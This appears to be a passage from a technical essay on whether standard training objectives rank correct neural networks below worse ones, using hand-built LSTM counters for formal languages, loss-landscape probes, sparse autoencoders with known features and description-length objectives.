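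The output layer probably explains part of it. The network computes the probability that some bracket is still open as σ(w · h − 0.5), where w is an output weight. If w is 1, an exact counter with one open bracket gives a probability of only 0.62, although the right answer is 1. A larger h raises this probability, and about 95% of the positions in the validation strings have an open bracket, so a unit that counts slightly too high can have a lower loss than an exact one.

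An exact counter with a much larger output weight and a matching bias would give nearly certain outputs at every position, so its loss would approach zero, the lowest possible value. The loss of a slightly wrong counter could also approach zero if the strings are short. With U = 0.9995, a bracket still counts for 97.5% of its value after 50 steps but for only 61% after 1,000. If the output layer is free to change, the loss therefore comes closer to ranking the two counters equally than to ranking the wrong one higher. When El-Naggar and colleagues repeated the grid with |b| between 0.5 and 2, the minimum was still not at the exact counter, but changes of that size are too small to make the outputs nearly certain.

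### Training from the correct weights

They also trained the network for 30 epochs with Adam, starting from the correct weights. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run, so the procedure already included a form of early stopping. Before training, the network was right on every string in every test set. The table shows the average percentage of strings that the trained networks got right at every position, excluding runs in which the loss barely fell.

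| Loss | Starting weights | 2–50 brackets | 52–100 brackets | 1,000 brackets | Average position of first error, 1,000 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Correct | 94.4% | 76.1% | 1.2% | 905 |
| Squared error | Random | 90.5% | 62.4% | 0.4% | 846 |
| Cross-entropy | Correct | 100% | 95.5% | 2.9% | 844 |
| Cross-entropy | Random | 97.3% | 83.9% | 8.3% | 848 |

Accuracy on the longest strings fell from 100% to 1.2% under squared error. When the unit also had a trainable bias, it fell to 0% under both losses. These figures overstate the decline, because a single error makes the whole string count as wrong, and the first error came on average about 900 symbols in. But on the longest strings, networks that started from the correct weights ended up little better than those that started from random ones, and under cross-entropy they did worse.

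The loss may not be the only cause. The learning rate was 0.01, and Adam's first step changes each weight by about that much, which is 20 times the largest change in U on the grid. With steps this large, the optimiser would have trouble keeping U within 0.0005 of 1 even if the loss had its minimum there. Repeating the experiment with a much smaller learning rate would help to separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate.

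Measured accuracy depends on the test strings. El-Naggar and colleagues also trained and tested networks on strings with many surplus closing brackets, which keep the count low. When training started from the correct weights, accuracy on strings of 1,000 brackets stayed at or near 100%. On a few strings with deeper nesting, the same networks' accuracy averaged between 42% and 68%.

El-Naggar's doctoral thesis, *What Really Counts* (2024), proves a similar theorem for a single unit without the max function. Training again failed to find the exact conditions, and moved away from them when it started there.

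### What a slice can miss

Finding no worse network with a lower loss in a slice is weak evidence that none exists, because the slice covers only 2 of the 108 dimensions. Li and colleagues approximate the average cosine between two random directions in n dimensions as √(2/(πn)). For n = 108 this is 0.08, so a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to the direction of such a network.

A slice can also look like a bowl when the full loss isn't one. Li and colleagues explain that the curvatures in a random slice are weighted averages of the curvatures in all dimensions. Suppose a loss has 108 dimensions, with a curvature of 1 in 107 of them and −5 in the other. The average is 0.94, so a typical slice would show a minimum. But if a slice curves downward, the full loss must also curve downward in at least one direction.

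The rescaling step multiplies each part of a direction by the length of the matching weights, so a group of weights that are all zero never moves. In the hand-built LSTM, all 36 weights that carry the previous output back into the gates and the candidate update are zero, as are the 18 weights from the input symbols to the input and forget gates. If each weight matrix is rescaled separately, at least half of the 108 parameters stay at zero throughout the slice. If all the weights into a neuron are rescaled as a single group, these zero weights do move. Lan and colleagues describe a group only as the weights "leading to a specific neuron", which fits both readings.

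Li and colleagues' code has an option that leaves biases unchanged, according to its instructions as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. In the hand-built network, only biases hold the input and forget gates open, so with that option and separate rescaling, no network in the slice could have a leaking counter, which is the most obvious way for an LSTM to miscount.

**Rescaled copies.** *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that judging a solution by the width of its valley can be misleading, because the weights of many ReLU networks can be rescaled to make the minimum arbitrarily sharper without changing the network's function. For example, if a network's output depends only on the product of its two weights and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and zero loss. The largest curvature at these minima is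 w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second.

Li and colleagues found that their plots of the loss around an image classifier's solutions mostly reflected the size of the weights. Without weight decay, the network trained on small batches seemed to lie in a wide valley and the one trained on large batches in a narrow one. With weight decay, the apparent widths reversed, although small batches gave better test results both times. Once they rescaled the plotted directions to account for weight size, flatter minima did go with lower test error in their experiments. But *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that on synthetic tasks, both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly. Rebuilding the network at a valley's lowest point and testing it is therefore a better way to judge it than measuring the valley's width.

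### The gradient and curvature at the good solution

The gradient at the correct network determines which way training would first move in all 108 dimensions. For the hand-built LSTM, we can calculate it by hand. An L2 penalty with λ = 0.1 contributes 2 · 0.1 · 254 = 50.8 to the gradient for each weight of 254, while cross-entropy contributes practically nothing because the gates are saturated. The network is therefore not at a minimum, even if it looks like one in a slice of the loss.

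But the gradient also does not point toward the lowest point of the slice. Following it shrinks the large weights and leaves the start symbol's weight into the counter close to zero. Training would at first pass through networks that still count correctly and have a smaller penalty. Finding out whether it later reaches a worse network requires following the path beyond the first step.

If the gradient is zero, the next thing to check is curvature. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss falls in some direction that a random slice could easily miss. For 108 parameters, the table has only 5,886 distinct entries, so calculating all of them takes little compute.

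For large networks, researchers usually compute only a few eigenvalues. *LossLens* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a tool for inspecting loss landscapes, uses the ten largest. These describe how steeply the loss rises, but we want to know whether it falls in any direction, so the smallest eigenvalue matters more. Li and colleagues computed the largest and smallest eigenvalues across their slices and found little hidden downward curvature in the regions that looked like bowls. That is reassuring for their image classifiers, but it may not hold for a hand-built counter.

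Derivatives describe a function only near a point. A saturated gate has a derivative of almost zero, so its weights seem not to matter, although a large enough change to them would open or close the gate.

### The path between the two solutions

A third probe measures the loss along a path from the correct network to the trained one. The simplest path is a straight line, (1 − t) · θ_good + t · θ_trained, with t going from 0 to 1. If the loss falls all the way, nothing along this path prevents training from moving from the correct network to the wrong one. A hump in between might explain why training never reached a correct network with a lower loss, which would be an optimiser failure.

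A straight line can cross a hump that a curved path would avoid. Two networks may also have the same hidden units in a different order, and averaging them then mixes unrelated weights. Xie and colleagues therefore describe a method that first searches for a curve with a low average loss and then calculates

mc = ½ · (L(θ) + L(θ′)) − L(γ*)

where θ and θ′ are the two networks and γ* is the point on the curve whose loss differs most from their average. If both networks have a loss of 0.36 and the curve peaks at 0.90, mc is −0.54, and there is a barrier. A value near zero means that a low path connects them. A positive value means that the curve contains a better-scoring network than the two ends have on average, so training had stopped short of what was available.

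Even this search can miss a low path that exists. But a path between the two solutions follows the direction we have a reason to care about, which a random slice almost certainly leaves out. Lan and colleagues took slices around each of their networks but don't report the loss along a path between them. With both sets of weights, a straight line would take 51 evaluations of the loss, compared with 2,601 for a slice.

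### The volume of good settings

An optimiser that starts from random weights is more likely to find a large region of good settings than a small one, and in many dimensions small differences in width multiply into a large difference in volume. If one region is half as wide as another in each of 108 directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of about 3 × 10³².

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, estimated such volumes at a range of distances from a trained network. At each distance r they computed

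φ(r) = (1/P) · log ⟨exp(−βL)⟩

where P is the number of parameters, β is a constant that they set to 100, and the angle brackets mean an average over all directions. Networks with a low loss dominate the average, so a high φ means that many good settings lie at that distance. Directions drawn uniformly at random would miss most of these settings, so Bae and Jeong used a sampling method that concentrates on them step by step.

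They trained small classifiers on 512 points and varied how much the two classes were mixed. More mixing made the volume shrink faster near the trained network, but farther out it shrank at nearly the same slow rate regardless of mixing. A single measure of flatness would not capture this dependence on distance. At r = 1, the networks that contributed to the average classified about 60% of the points correctly for the most mixed data and about 93% for the least mixed.

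Comparing φ around a hand-built and a trained network would be harder. Bae and Jeong measure distance in the raw size of the weights, so distances around a network with weights of 127 would not be comparable to distances around one with weights of 2. Rescaled copies of a network would again give different results.

A related measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how the volume shrinks as the loss requirement gets stricter. Near a minimum, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^κ, where κ is the coefficient. For an ordinary bowl in 108 dimensions, κ is 54. Flat directions reduce κ, and a lower κ means more settings are almost as good as the best one. Both volume measures can help explain why training tends to find one of two solutions with nearly equal losses, but neither can identify the intended solution.

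### When the good solution is a very narrow minimum

A correct network can have the lowest loss and still be almost impossible to find by training. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Flipping any single bit changes the answer. Researchers have built transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that compute parity, but they have consistently struggled to find such solutions by training.

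Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the difficulty to the shape of the loss. They proved that transformers that fit functions like parity must sit in very steep minima. In their experiments, these minima became steeper as the strings got longer, but the steepness barely changed for majority, the task of deciding whether most bits are 1. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) summarises the finding as showing that transformers that fit functions like parity occupy only a small volume of weight space.

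Hahn and Rofin's result applies to every transformer of the kind they analysed that fits parity. The sharp copies that Dinh and colleagues constructed are different, because a ReLU network in a sharp minimum may have an equivalent copy in a flatter one. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) links the steepness to the function that part of the network has to approximate, which switches between even and odd as the count rises. This rapid switching should produce large curvature.

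Parity labels contain no noise, so an exact solution can reach the lowest possible loss, and the objective isn't the cause when training fails to find one. A slice around a parity network would probably show the lowest loss at the centre, but it wouldn't show that training would almost never get there. A slice around some other network could pass straight through the solution without showing it, because the loss is computed only at grid points. If the low region is 0.01 wide in both directions and the grid points are 0.04 apart, a randomly placed grid misses it 15 times out of 16.

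## Training from the known good solution

A low-loss neighbour of the correct network matters only if training would end up there. Starting training at the known good solution tests this directly, by showing whether the network stays there, improves or gets worse. A training run follows the gradient through all the dimensions at once, unlike a random slice. When El-Naggar and colleagues ran this test on their bracket counter, it lost its ability to count long strings.

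It is harmless for the network to leave its starting point if the new network is at least as good, which is the standard that Abudy and colleagues set. If the network stays where it started, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because cross-entropy has almost no gradient at the hand-built LSTM's saturated gates. Training without a penalty would hardly move those weights even if much better-scoring networks existed elsewhere.

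We also need the value of the objective before and after training. If training ends at a worse network with a lower objective, the objective ranks the two networks wrongly. If the objective rose, the optimiser failed to minimise it, perhaps because its steps were too large, and the run is no evidence about how the objective ranks them.

### Genetic search from a correct network

Abudy and colleagues ran this test on six formal languages:

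- aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ;
- Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, which contain well-matched brackets of one and two kinds;
- nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1));
- Toy-English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

For each language they had a small recurrent network that matched the true probabilities. They trained with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty, in three settings. Two of these used a genetic algorithm. In the first, the algorithm started with one copy of the correct network among random ones and could change the architecture as well as the weights. In the second, it started with only copies of the correct network and could change only weights and biases.

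The table shows the percentage by which the final network's test loss exceeded the lowest possible value. The correct networks started at 0.0% or 0.1%. An asterisk means the true loss was infinite, because the network gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred.

| Language | Architecture and weights: no penalty | L1 | L2 | Weights only: no penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 13.0* | 0.2* | 11.4* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
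| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.2* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Dyck-1 | 15.1* | 7.5* | 10.7* | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Dyck-2 | 12.5* | 16.1* | 21.3* | 19.5* | 2.8* | 11.2* |
| Nested sums | 7.0* | 1.0* | 1.4* | 21.3* | 0.4* | 5.1* |
| Toy-English | 39.4* | 12.6* | 21.0* | 38.4* | 12.7* | 39.3* |

The exact size of the figures marked with an asterisk means little. To avoid infinite losses, Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero probability with 10⁻¹⁰, which adds about 33 bits to the loss for each mistake. The 39.4% for Toy-English is an excess of 1.76 bits per string, roughly what one such mistake in every 19 strings would add. A smaller replacement value would have made the percentage larger. But giving zero probability to something that happens is a definite error, and the correct networks didn't make it.

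The losses without a penalty are unsurprising, because the training samples were small, apparently about 500 strings per language, and the search allowed networks up to three times the correct network's description length, which left room to memorise the samples. The results with L1 and L2 are more informative, because these penalties are supposed to prevent memorisation.

The full results list the training loss and the size of the weights separately, so we can check the ranking. In 19 of the 24 runs with a penalty, the final network has both a lower training loss and smaller weights than the correct one. With L1 and architecture search on Toy-English, for example, the training loss fell from 2,233 to 2,209 bits and the L1 sum fell from 49 to 15. In those runs, the final network therefore scores better on the objective than the correct one at any penalty strength. This is much stronger evidence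 than the L1 and L2 slices for the LSTM.

A different correct network with smaller weights might still do better. For nested sums, one candidate is the compact network that Abudy and colleagues found using description length. Its L1 sum is 20.25 instead of 47.75, and it fits the training data about equally well. But the network from the weights-only search with L1 has an even lower L1 sum, 16.88, and fits the training data 25 bits better. So at least for this language, a poor choice of correct network doesn't explain the result.

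The misranking could still be a sampling problem, since all of these final networks fitted the training sample better than the correct network did. Repeating the search with more training strings would show how much of it remains.

### Gradient descent from a correct network

In the third setting, Abudy and colleagues used gradient descent, which requires activation functions with useful derivatives. They had correct networks with such functions for only three languages. The table again shows the test loss as a percentage above the lowest possible value.

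| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Abudy and colleagues write that networks are "actively pushed away from perfect initializations" by L1, L2 and training without a penalty. Gradient descent without a penalty does push them away, but only very slightly. On aⁿbⁿ, the total training loss fell by 2.85 bits out of 1,532. Fitting four parameters to noise would lower the loss by about as much, at the coin example's rate of half a nat per parameter. The Dyck-1 network wasn't perfect to begin with, since its test loss started 0.8% above the optimum.

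However, the small changes don't prove that the networks still count, because long strings hardly affect the test loss. On aⁿbⁿ, for example, the final network from the genetic search with L1 assigned zero probability to at least one correct symbol, yet its test loss was only 0.2% above the optimum, the same as for gradient descent without a penalty. A direct test on long strings, like the one by El-Naggar and colleagues, would be easy to add.

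The L1 and L2 penalties, both weighted at λ = 1, did more harm, but the set-up makes this hard to interpret. With L1, the number of bits needed to encode the training data rose by between 7 and 17, while the L1 sum fell by only about 0.7 to 1.3. If the loss is the total over the training set, training therefore made the objective worse in all three L1 runs, and also in the L2 run on Dyck-1, which would be an optimiser failure. If the loss is an average per prediction, as is usual, the objective improved in all six runs, but the penalty is then enormous relative to the loss. The aⁿbⁿ network starts with an L1 sum of 57, so a network with all its weights at zero would score much better on the objective, as it did under the penalties that Lan and colleagues tried.

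The runs were also short. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 for 1,000 epochs, so with one step per epoch no weight could move much more than 0.1. Consistent with this, L1 training on aⁿbⁿ reduced the L1 sum only from 56.86 to 56.17, about what we'd get if seven weights each moved 0.1 toward zero. The sum of squares implies that at least one weight was 12.6 or larger, and at this speed that weight would need more than 126,000 epochs to reach zero.

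The penalised runs stopped near the beginning of the path, and each used a single random seed. They show which way training first moves, but the test is about where it ends. It would be more useful to repeat them with a moderate penalty and continue until the objective stops falling. Until someone does, the evidence for the claim about standard objectives comes mainly from the genetic searches.

### Does gradient descent favour simple solutions anyway?

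Few people train networks with genetic algorithms, and some researchers think that ordinary training has a built-in preference for solutions that generalise. Abudy and colleagues reply that gradient descent owes its successes to incomplete minimisation. They add that the correct networks aren't even local minima of the penalised objectives, so gradient descent moves away from them too. They are right about the local minima, but a network can easily fail to be one. An L2 penalty has a slope at every non-zero weight, so a network built without the penalty would be at a minimum only if the slope of the cross-entropy happened to cancel it.

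*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), one of the papers they cite for the opposing view, makes a strong case for a built-in bias, though mostly not one that comes from gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on yes-or-no functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. They trained on 64 inputs and tested on the other 64, so 2⁶⁴ different functions fitted the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs.

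They then drew the weights of a network at random, 100 million times, and recorded which function each network computed. This gives a prior, the probability P(f) of getting function f before any training. It falls roughly as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is the complexity of the function, estimated by how well its table of outputs compresses. The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. Without the bias, nearly all networks would compute complex functions.

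To test whether this prior matters, Mingard and colleagues made the random starting weights larger, which weakens the bias. The simplest functions were still around 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this no longer offset the huge number of complex ones. These networks generalised much worse on simple targets, although the loss and the optimiser were the same. The researchers could also predict fairly accurately how complex the trained networks' functions would be by combining the prior with how well functions of each complexity fit the data.

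This is good evidence that the architecture and the starting weights favour simple functions, though Mingard and colleagues don't rule out that gradient descent adds a useful bias of its own. Abudy and colleagues' experiment can't refute the main finding, because the preference for simple functions takes effect through random starting weights, and a run that starts at a correct network doesn't have them.

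The finding also doesn't justify using the standard objectives on formal languages. In the seven-bit task, very many functions tie at zero training error, so the prior can determine which one is learned. On a random sample of aⁿbⁿ strings, however, the correct solution scores worse than its rivals under these objectives. Mingard and colleagues also recorded each network when it first reached zero training error, which is a stopping rule, so their results don't show what further training would do. When they mislabelled a quarter or half of the training images in another task, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, makes the general point that a bias towards simplicity helps with structured data but probably hurts with more random data.

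Even without noise, the bias may not favour the intended solution. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer from random weights on parity with strings of up to 20 bits. With the ordinary loss, it got every training string right but only 56.4% of strings with 21 to 40 bits, where guessing would get about half. They also trained a network from random weights with an objective based on description length, and it got 60.4% of the longer strings right. A correct network that they compiled got all of them right and had a far lower loss on the same objective, so the optimiser had failed to find the better solution.

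### Sparse autoencoders with known features

A clearer case of training away from a correct solution comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to interpret language models. At each word or piece of a word, a layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Many researchers assume that these are approximately a sum of features, each a fixed direction that stands for a concept such as "country" or "starts with C". An SAE is a small network that tries to recover the features. It turns the activations x into a set of values a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

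x̂ = W · a + b

Each value in a is called a latent, and the corresponding column of W is its direction. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², usually with a limit or a penalty on how many latents are active. The average number of active latents is called L0. Ideally, each latent would match one true feature.

Because nobody knows the true features of a real language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, made artificial activations from features they chose. A small version had five features at right angles to each other, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. An SAE with L0 set to 2 learned all five exactly.

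They then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct features, but training moved the SAE away from them. The latents for the other four features picked up a small positive component of the first feature when it tended to occur with those four, and a negative component when it tended to occur without them. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them.

The objective explains why. In a larger version with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5 and compared errors on 100,000 new samples:

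| SAE | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Trained, with mixed features | 2.73 |
| Built from the true features | 4.88 |

By Ng's rule, this misranking is a failure of the objective. A small sample doesn't explain it, because training used 15 million artificial samples and the comparison used fresh ones. The misranking would remain even with unlimited data, unlike the one under plain cross-entropy on aⁿbⁿ.

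An example from their proof shows how mixing helps. Suppose that feature f₁ occurs alone 40% of the time, f₁ and f₂ occur together 40% of the time, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. Both have length 1, and only one latent may be active at once. If the first latent points exactly along f₁, it is perfect when f₁ is alone but misses f₂ completely when both occur, for an average error of 0.4 · 1 = 0.4. If it points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ instead, the error is 0.308 when f₁ is alone and 0.077 when both occur:

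0.4 · 0.308 + 0.4 · 0.077 = 0.154

The proof keeps the second latent fixed at f₂. If we let it point along f₁ + f₂ instead and leave the first at f₁, the error falls to zero. But this solution doesn't recover f₂, and the purpose of an SAE is to recover the features that generated the data. One could still argue that it describes the data reasonably, since f₂ never occurs alone in this example.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct features aren't even a local minimum when L0 is too low. When an input contains features i and j, the limit can keep latent j switched off while latent i is active. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε then rebuilds some of the missing feature, which reduces the squared error by about 2ε · mᵢ · mⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs, any increase in error is proportional to ε², which is much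 smaller when ε is small, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error.

The theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. Because the strengths are positive, the formula always favours adding a positive amount of the other feature, whether or not the features are correlated. But the trained SAEs added a negative amount when the features were negatively correlated and none when they were uncorrelated. This may be because the proof assumes an SAE without bias terms, while the SAEs in the experiments had them.

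### Repairing the objective in time

In these experiments the fault was in one setting, L0, and correcting it was enough. With L0 at 11, the SAE learned all 50 features. With L0 at 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training. An SAE that started with L0 at 20 and moved gradually to 11 recovered the features, while one that started at 2 and moved to 11 ended with many wrong latents. The second SAE had the right objective for the last part of its training but seemed to be stuck in a local minimum, so the early objective failure had become an optimiser failure.

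People who compare SAEs usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and choose the method with the lowest error. When L0 is too low, they would reject a perfect SAE in favour of one that mixes features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best L0 for a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b is around 200 to 250, but most of the public SAEs they looked at have an L0 below 100. Their estimate is less certain than the results on artificial data because the true features are unknown, so it relies on how similar the latents' directions are to each other and how well the latents predict human labels.

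Setting L0 correctly isn't always enough for an SAE to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test with 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, so the features overlap heavily. L0 matched the true average of 20. Three kinds of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth kind, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data, so the task was possible in that version. Starting the other three at the true features would help show whether their objective or their optimiser was at fault.

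More flexible SAEs can have the same problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) that SAEs with a Matching Pursuit encoder achieved lower reconstruction error by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true features.

Sometimes training also fails to reach the wrong solution that the objective favours. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) studied features that occur only when some other feature is present. In the two-feature case, the best solution under the exact sparse-coding objective is known to merge such features. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs from separate random starts. None recovered all the features, and none merged them. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but their latents typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 to the nearest true feature, below the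 0.95 that counted as a match. A better optimiser might therefore replace these blurred latents with merged ones, which would still be wrong.

### Possible outcomes

The table lists the possible results of training from a known good solution, assuming the behaviour test includes rare but important cases, such as long strings.

| Objective after training | Behaviour after training | What it implies |
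|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The good solution is at or near a local minimum, or the gradient there is too small to move it. A worse solution elsewhere may still score better. |
| Lower | As good or better | Leaving was harmless. The new network is a better reference for comparing scores. |
| Lower | Worse | The objective misranks the two networks. Repeating the run with more data shows whether the sample is to blame. |
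| Higher | Worse | The optimiser moved uphill. The run needs smaller steps before it can test the objective. |
| Still falling | Any | The run was too short to show where training ends. |
| Lower than in runs from random weights | Still good | The runs from random weights were optimiser failures. |

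## Replacing the objective with description length

In most of the genetic searches that started from a correct network, the L1 and L2 objectives ranked a worse network above it. Lan and colleagues and Abudy and colleagues propose replacing these penalties with the number of bits it takes to write the network down. Training would then minimise the full description length,

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits for the network and |D:H| is the total cross-entropy on the training data, also in bits. A Bayesian would read the sum as a prior of 2^(−|H|) combined with the fit to the data. This puts the preference for simple solutions inside the objective, which is where Well and colleagues argue it belongs.

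The coin example shows what changes. Seven heads in ten tosses made plain cross-entropy rank p = 0.7 above the true value of 0.5. In the code that Lan and colleagues use, 7/10 takes 17 bits and 1/2 takes 9:

| Data | Total for p = 1/2 | Total for p = 7/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 9 + 10 = 19 | 17 + 8.8 = 25.8 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | 9 + 1,000 = 1,009 | 17 + 881.3 = 898.3 |

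After ten tosses, the objective now favours the fair coin. It favours the biased one once the better fit to the data offsets the longer description. But it can also make the opposite mistake. If the coin does land heads 70% of the time, and the sample shows exactly that share, the objective still favours 1/2 until about 67 tosses.

### Writing weights as fractions

Lan and colleagues write each weight as a signed fraction. They encode a whole number as a row of 1s, one for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. The number of 1s before the first 0 gives the number of digits that follow, so the code needs no gaps between numbers. The weight +2/5 becomes 1 for the plus sign, 11010 for the 2 and 1110101 for the 5, which makes 13 bits.

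For an LSTM with a fixed architecture, the description consists of the memory size followed by all the weights. Abudy and colleagues' networks also differ in architecture, so their descriptions also list the units, activation functions and connections. The table gives the description lengths of some individual weights.

| Weight | Fraction | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 2/5 | 13 |
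| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 |
| 0.87109375 | 223/256 | 37 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 57 |

For a positive weight, the L1 penalty is λ times the number in the first column. L1 and L2 both penalize the last weight least because it is the smallest. Abudy and colleagues use this weight to show that a small number can be complicated.

The weight 223/256 comes from an older construction that Lan and colleagues borrow to make the same point. It stores a list of bits wᵢ as

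Σᵢ (2wᵢ + 1)/4ⁱ

The list 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 + 3/256 = 223/256. To read the first bit, a network checks whether the value is above 1/2. It can then multiply the value by 4 and subtract 3 if the bit was 1, or 1 if it was 0, to get the code for the rest of the list. However long the list is, the value stays below 1 and the L1 penalty stays below λ. But the description length under the fraction code grows by 8 bits for every bit stored.

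Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably never find weights like these. The trick is also limited because a 32-bit weight can't hold more than 32 bits. But the searches by Abudy and colleagues show that small weights can carry extra information in less contrived ways.

### The sum for aⁿbⁿ

The table shows the known good network for aⁿbⁿ and the networks that the search over architecture and weights found under each objective.

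| Network | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squares | Model bits | Data bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known good | 7.00 | 15.00 | 139 | 1,531.8 | 1,670.8 |
| Description length | 7.00 | 15.00 | 139 | 1,529.4 | 1,668.4 |
| L1 | 5.46 | 10.54 | 460 | 1,498.1 | 1,958.1 |
| L2 | 5.52 | 2.92 | 600 | 1,514.7 | 2,114.7 |
| No penalty | 33.95 | 110.80 | 430 | 1,488.2 | 1,918.2 |

The network trained without a penalty saves 44 bits on the data but needs 291 more bits for the model, so its total is 247 bits longer. The L1 and L2 networks have smaller weights than the known good one, yet take more than three times as many bits to encode.

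A more complex network can still give the shorter total description if the number of bits it saves grows with the data. The 44-bit saving was measured on a sample of apparently about 500 strings. If it reflected a real pattern, it would grow with the sample and exceed the 291 bits at about 3,300 strings. But the network would save nothing on new strings if it had only memorised accidents of the sample.

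The search using description length found a network that differs slightly from the known good one. It has the same length, fits the sample 2.4 bits better and has a test loss 0.1% above the optimum. So even this objective ranks the correct network slightly too low, because some changes to a network add no bits to its length.

### Results for all six languages

Abudy and colleagues ran both genetic searches with description length as the objective. The gap is again the percentage by which the test loss exceeds the lowest possible value, and an asterisk marks a test loss that was originally infinite.

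| Language | Known good, bits | Architecture and weights: bits | Gap | Weights only: bits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1 | 139 | 0.1 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0 | 239 | 0.0 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1 | 113 | 0.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0 | 490 | 0.0 |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4 | 635 | 0.1 |
| Toy-English | 870 | 414 | 2.0* | 552 | 0.8 |

These results are far better than those for L1 and L2, whose gaps reached 16% and 39%. But on Dyck-2 and Toy-English, the architecture search started from a perfect network and still ended at a worse one, so the results didn't meet Abudy and colleagues' own standard.

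On Dyck-2, the search selected a network that needs 9 more bits to encode the data and 252 fewer to encode the model. On Toy-English, it selected one that fits the training data slightly better than the known good network and has a description less than half as long. That network assigns zero probability to a string that occurs in the language, the same kind of error the L1 and L2 networks made. If such a string had appeared in the training data, encoding it would have taken infinitely many bits.

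The negative gap for nested sums isn't an improvement either. The test set stops at 40 symbols, so a network that gives too much probability to short strings can score below the optimum.

As with L1, these comparisons depend on which correct network we use. To match the chosen network on Dyck-2, a correct network with the same fit as the known good one would have to be at most 335 bits long, but the shortest correct one in the table is 490. On Toy-English, the limit is 413 bits, and the known good network is 870. Either the search failed to find correct networks that are short enough, or none exist and the objective misranks solutions on these samples.

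More data should help in either case, since the number of bits needed to describe the model stays fixed while the number needed to encode the data grows. For Dyck-2, the 490-bit network would start to have the shorter total description length at about 3,500 strings if we use the excess test loss, or about 9,300 if we use the training loss. More data doesn't have this effect on Lan and colleagues' L1 and L2 objectives, because they add a fixed penalty to an average loss, so the penalty has the same weight however many strings there are.

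### A leaky counter with a shorter description

For the aⁿbⁿ LSTM, we can find by hand a worse network with a better description-length score. The hand-built counter works because a bias of 127, which takes 19 bits to encode, holds its forget gate at practically 1. A bias of 7 takes only 11 bits, but it sets the gate to 0.9991, so the counter loses about a thousandth of its value at every step.

Based on the published weights, the changed network still gets every predictable symbol right up to n = 25, then starts to end strings too early. The longest training string has n = 21, so the leak adds less than a tenth of a bit to the encoded data while shortening the encoded model by 8 bits. The leaky counter therefore has a shorter total description length than the exact one.

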